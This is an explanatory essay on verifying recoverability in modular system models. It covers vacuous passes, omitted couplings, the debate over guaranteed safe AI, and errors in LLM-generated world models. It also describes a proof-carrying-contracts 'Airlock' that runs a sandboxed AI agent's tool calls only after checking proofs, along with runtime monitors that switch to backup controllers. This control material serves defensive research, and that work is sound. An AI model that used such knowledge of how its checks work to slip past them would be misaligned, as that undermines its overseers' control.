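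- To undo a merge of states, they search the original module for a path with the same visible events that ends in one of the states behind the merged end state. Any way back from that original state would also be a way back from the merged state, so if the merged state has none, neither does the original.

The rule for certain conflicts requires extra work. Suppose that after *call*, a module can recover only through *reset*, which may either restore it or jam it permanently. The rule treats the state after *call* as doomed, so the path in the shrunken model ends there. If the other modules block *reset*, that path is complete. If they allow it, the original module could still recover at that point, so Malik and Ware have to extend the path through *reset* into the jam. They have to search the rest of the system to find out which case applies.

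Malik and Ware tested the method on 24 unrecoverable models with up to 3.91 × 10²² states. Undoing the merges took at most 0.6 seconds in total, but extending paths was sometimes slow. For one railway model, extending the path took 466 seconds, while the whole check took 6.7 seconds without the certain-conflicts rule. That model cannot recover even from its initial state, so the shortest counterexample has no moves. The tool found this counterexample without the rule but returned a path of 203 moves with it. Malik and Ware point out that an extended path can still be useful because it is more specific about the fault.

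### Real failures and false alarms

A failure found by exact merging is always real, because shrinking the modules does not change the answer. An interface, however, may get stuck where its module would not. When a check with interfaces fails, the teams can find out whether the failure is real in three steps:

1. Each team checks whether its real module can produce its own part of the path. If a module cannot, its interface allows too much, and the team should refine the interface to exclude that sequence.
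2. If every module can, the teams start the real modules from the end of the path and search for a way back. If a module could be in several states at that point, they have to try every combination. If all of them can recover, an interface has left out a move that its module is certain to have, or has merged states that differ. The team should refine the interface and repeat the whole check, since another path may still fail.
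3. If the search from any of these combinations ends without finding a recovered state, the failure is real. The states it visited form the set needed for the proof, and the teams have to change the design.

The second step can take a lot of computation because it composes the real modules. It starts from only a few states, though, and may finish even if a direct check of the whole model would not.

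When a contract fails because a neighbour breaks its assumption, the test is to run the neighbour's forbidden behaviour against the real module. Suppose A's contract assumes that B holds at most 1 unit while A has the token, but B sometimes holds 2. If A can still reach the 8 units it needs, as it can here, A's team should weaken the assumption to 2. If B sometimes holds 3, A can never finish while it has the token, and the teams have to change the design.

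A module may also miss its own deadline. If it recovers after 9 steps instead of the promised 5, the system is still recoverable, and the team can extend the deadline unless someone depends on recovery within 5 steps. If the module never recovers by the named procedure, another might still work, so the team should look for one before concluding that recovery is impossible.

### Passes that prove little

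Most model checkers produce a counterexample after a failure but no further information after a pass, according to *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* Yet *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites a finding by Beer and colleagues that typically 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also found that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment.

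The standard test for a vacuous pass replaces part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the check again. If the formula still passes, that part made no difference. The test can never detect a vacuous pass when the whole formula is `AG EF recovered`, because no state satisfies "false" and `AG EF false` therefore fails in every model with an initial state. Engineers have to vary the assumptions, the recovery set or the model instead. They also have to vary these themselves for the hand-written checks around AI agents, such as test suites, because *Bounded Loops* (2026) finds no equivalent of automatic vacuity detection for them.

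A contract passes automatically if no environment can meet its assumption. For example, one engineer might assume that a machine calls the repair depot at every step, while another adds that it waits three steps between calls. No machine can do both, so every depot meets the contract, even one that never repairs anything. The standard test is to replace the guarantee with "false". If the contract still passes, the assumption is impossible to meet. An assumption that can be met may still exclude every fault. To detect this, the engineer can use the tool to search for a run in which a fault occurs and the system then recovers.

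A recovery set may include bad states. Suppose a team defines services X and Y as recovered when no requests are waiting. If both services crash and lose their requests, nothing is waiting, so the check counts a total outage as a recovery. To test for this, the team can delete every restart and repair move from the model. If the check still passes, the recovery set is too wide.

The recovery condition may also be split between modules. For the two heaters that share a button, "heater 1 can always get back to off" and "heater 2 can always get back to off" are both true, even in the full model. But the team needs AG EF (heater 1 off and heater 2 off), which is false. A quick test is to look for a reachable state in which every module has recovered. If there is none, the joint formula is false despite the separate passes. Finding one doesn't prove the formula, so the team still has to check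 it.

Sometimes recovery is possible but nobody has a reason to carry it out. For example, the pump's repair crew might belong to a company that earns more elsewhere. The check still passes because the model contains *return*. To test for this, the engineer can list who has to make each move on the way back and mark a move as a may move if nobody has a duty or incentive to make it. The engineer can then run the test for may and must moves. If the pump fails this test, the operator needs a second crew or an agreement that obliges the first one to return.

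### Leaving out the pool

The hardest empty pass to detect comes from a missing coupling. Suppose the teams model jobs A and B but forget the pool. The jobs then share no events, and each can always draw the units it needs and finish. This model is recoverable, so it correctly passes under the rule for modules without shared events.

| | Pool left out | Pool included |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 72 | 57 |
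| States with no return | 0 | 10 |
| Most units held at once | 15 | 10 |

In the model without the pool, the state (4, 3) looks harmless, because A can draw 4 more units and finish, and then B can do the same. In reality, only 3 units are free, and each job needs 4 more.

The last row of the table shows how someone could notice the mistake. The model without the pool can reach the state (8, 7), in which the jobs hold 15 units, and anyone who knows that only 10 exist will see that this is impossible. Teams can therefore use the tool to find the most extreme states and show them to people who know the real system. They can also look for moves that the model allows but the real system blocks, such as a draw that A has to wait to make.

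A model can omit a coupling without producing an impossible state. If it leaves out the temperature through which a load balancer and a thermal manager affect each other, every combination of their states may look plausible. No calculation on the model alone can establish that the list of couplings is complete, but changing the load on one module and watching the modules that are supposed to be independent of it can help reveal missing ones.

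### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

This is a small instance of the main objection to guaranteed safe AI. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather analyse threats directly, although he supports formal verification as one method among several.

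Andrew Dickson (2024) makes the objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers formally verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof covered faults in the program, not the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk. Dickson adds that precise models of people would need data that nobody can collect, and that a proof about a machine's design does not show that the actual machine matches the design.

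Supporters reply that the model need not be precise, as long as it allows everything the real system might do. For example, it could include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. They propose the method for well-understood systems such as electricity grids, not for chatbots. While the system runs, a monitor would compare it with the model and switch to a backup controller if they diverged. Supporters also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. Some critics still doubt that a model loose enough to be true of a complex system could be used to prove anything useful.

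The reply doesn't fully cover recoverability, because a model that allows too many moves may include one that doesn't exist in reality but is the only way back. Such a model can still be used to prove that something never happens. But if it includes a repair crew that doesn't exist, the pump passes the recoverability check even though it would stay broken. The model therefore has to distinguish may moves from must moves. The monitor also has to act in time. In the example of the two jobs, switching to a backup controller doesn't help once A holds 4 units and B holds 3.

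### How faithful are generated models?

Language models can already write formal world models, which makes it possible to measure part of the gap. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to formalise nine games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict check for whether they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference models the researchers had written.

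In the games, the most common error was adding structure. In one case, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the rules excluded and produced a model with 101 states. In open-ended situations, four of the five language models more often left out expected elements. Both errors matter for recoverability, because an invented move can create a false way back and an omitted move can hide a dead end.

The 28 matches probably understate how many models were usable, because the comparison also penalises reasonable differences in detail. However, it covers only the next three moves, so it can miss later differences. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how the errors affect conclusions about reversibility. Since identical requests often produced different models, an easy test would be to generate several models from the same request and compare their results on recoverability. If they disagree about whether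 the same system is recoverable, at least one is wrong.

Even when a world model predicts accurately, errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can lead to unsafe decisions, according to *Towards Safe World Models*. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that a few hard goals can weaken a guarantee meant to cover every possible goal until it guarantees nothing. It instead certifies the accuracy of only particular transitions in an agent's implied world model. These certificates could support the moves on a recovery path, but an uncertified transition might still lead to a dead end.

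### Compliance and safety

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* separates what a proof about a model establishes from what has to be true of the world. An AI agent in a sandbox can act only through approved tools. With each call, it must supply a proof that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the call, in every case the tool models allow. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. If the Airlock, its proof checker and the tool models work as assumed, the clauses hold at every moment, whatever the agent intends. This property, called compliance, concerns the contract's description of the world.

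Compliance implies safety in the world under two further conditions. The paper calls them fidelity and adequacy:

- **Fidelity** means that the description stays true as the world changes. A record that a hotel confirmed a booking remains true after a cancellation, but a record that the room is still reserved does not.
- **Adequacy** means that any world fitting a compliant description is safe. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so an agent could comply with every clause and arrange a useless trip.

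In a payment contract with a budget of 2,000 euros, the Airlock could record the maximum cost of each payment before sending it. If the provider never charges more than that maximum, actual spending never exceeds the recorded total, so keeping the total below 2,000 euros keeps spending below it too. The agent's proofs cannot establish that the provider respects the maximum, so someone else has to take responsibility for that assumption.

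A refused call is not always dangerous, because the proof has to cover every situation consistent with what the agent can see. If the agent running job A cannot see B's holdings, it cannot prove that a fourth draw is safe, even when B holds only 2 units. Showing the agent who has the token would solve this without changing the jobs.

A clause could keep the jobs out of the ten states with no return, but it would not make them finish, because the framework guarantees safety and not progress. A deadline can ensure that the contract ends in time, but ending it does not return units that a job still holds. However, the contract can withhold a payment until the agent proves that the work is complete, which gives someone a reason to carry out a recovery.

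### How modules help and hurt

Dividing the model into modules makes fidelity easier to check. The team that runs the pump can compare the pump's description with its maintenance records, and the hotel can vouch for its own bookings. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* organises these claims in a tree that records which ones the parties have proved, who is responsible for the others, and which risks the parties accept. If a payment provider changes its access rules, the parties can use the tree to find the contracts they need to review.

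Modules also help a team decide what to validate first. The team can change one must move at a time to a may move and repeat the recoverability test. If the test still passes, the remaining guarantees are enough for recovery. For the pump, the test fails if either *return* or *repair* is no longer guaranteed, so the operator should examine those two claims first.

Correct module descriptions must still be combined with care. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, each module's description lists what can change while the module is idle, and the proofs combine only if the other modules cause no other changes. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module's description has to include that change. The basic theorem covers modules with separate resources and records. Jobs that share a pool need an additional argument, and so does the claim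 that the contract as a whole is adequate.

Couplings are also easy to overlook because no single team owns them. Thirty modules may have thirty teams to check their descriptions, but they form 435 pairs, and any pair might interact in a way that neither team has recorded. Testing each module separately would not reveal these interactions, so the teams also need joint drills in which they cause several faults at once and then try to recover the real system, or a realistic copy if the real one might not recover.
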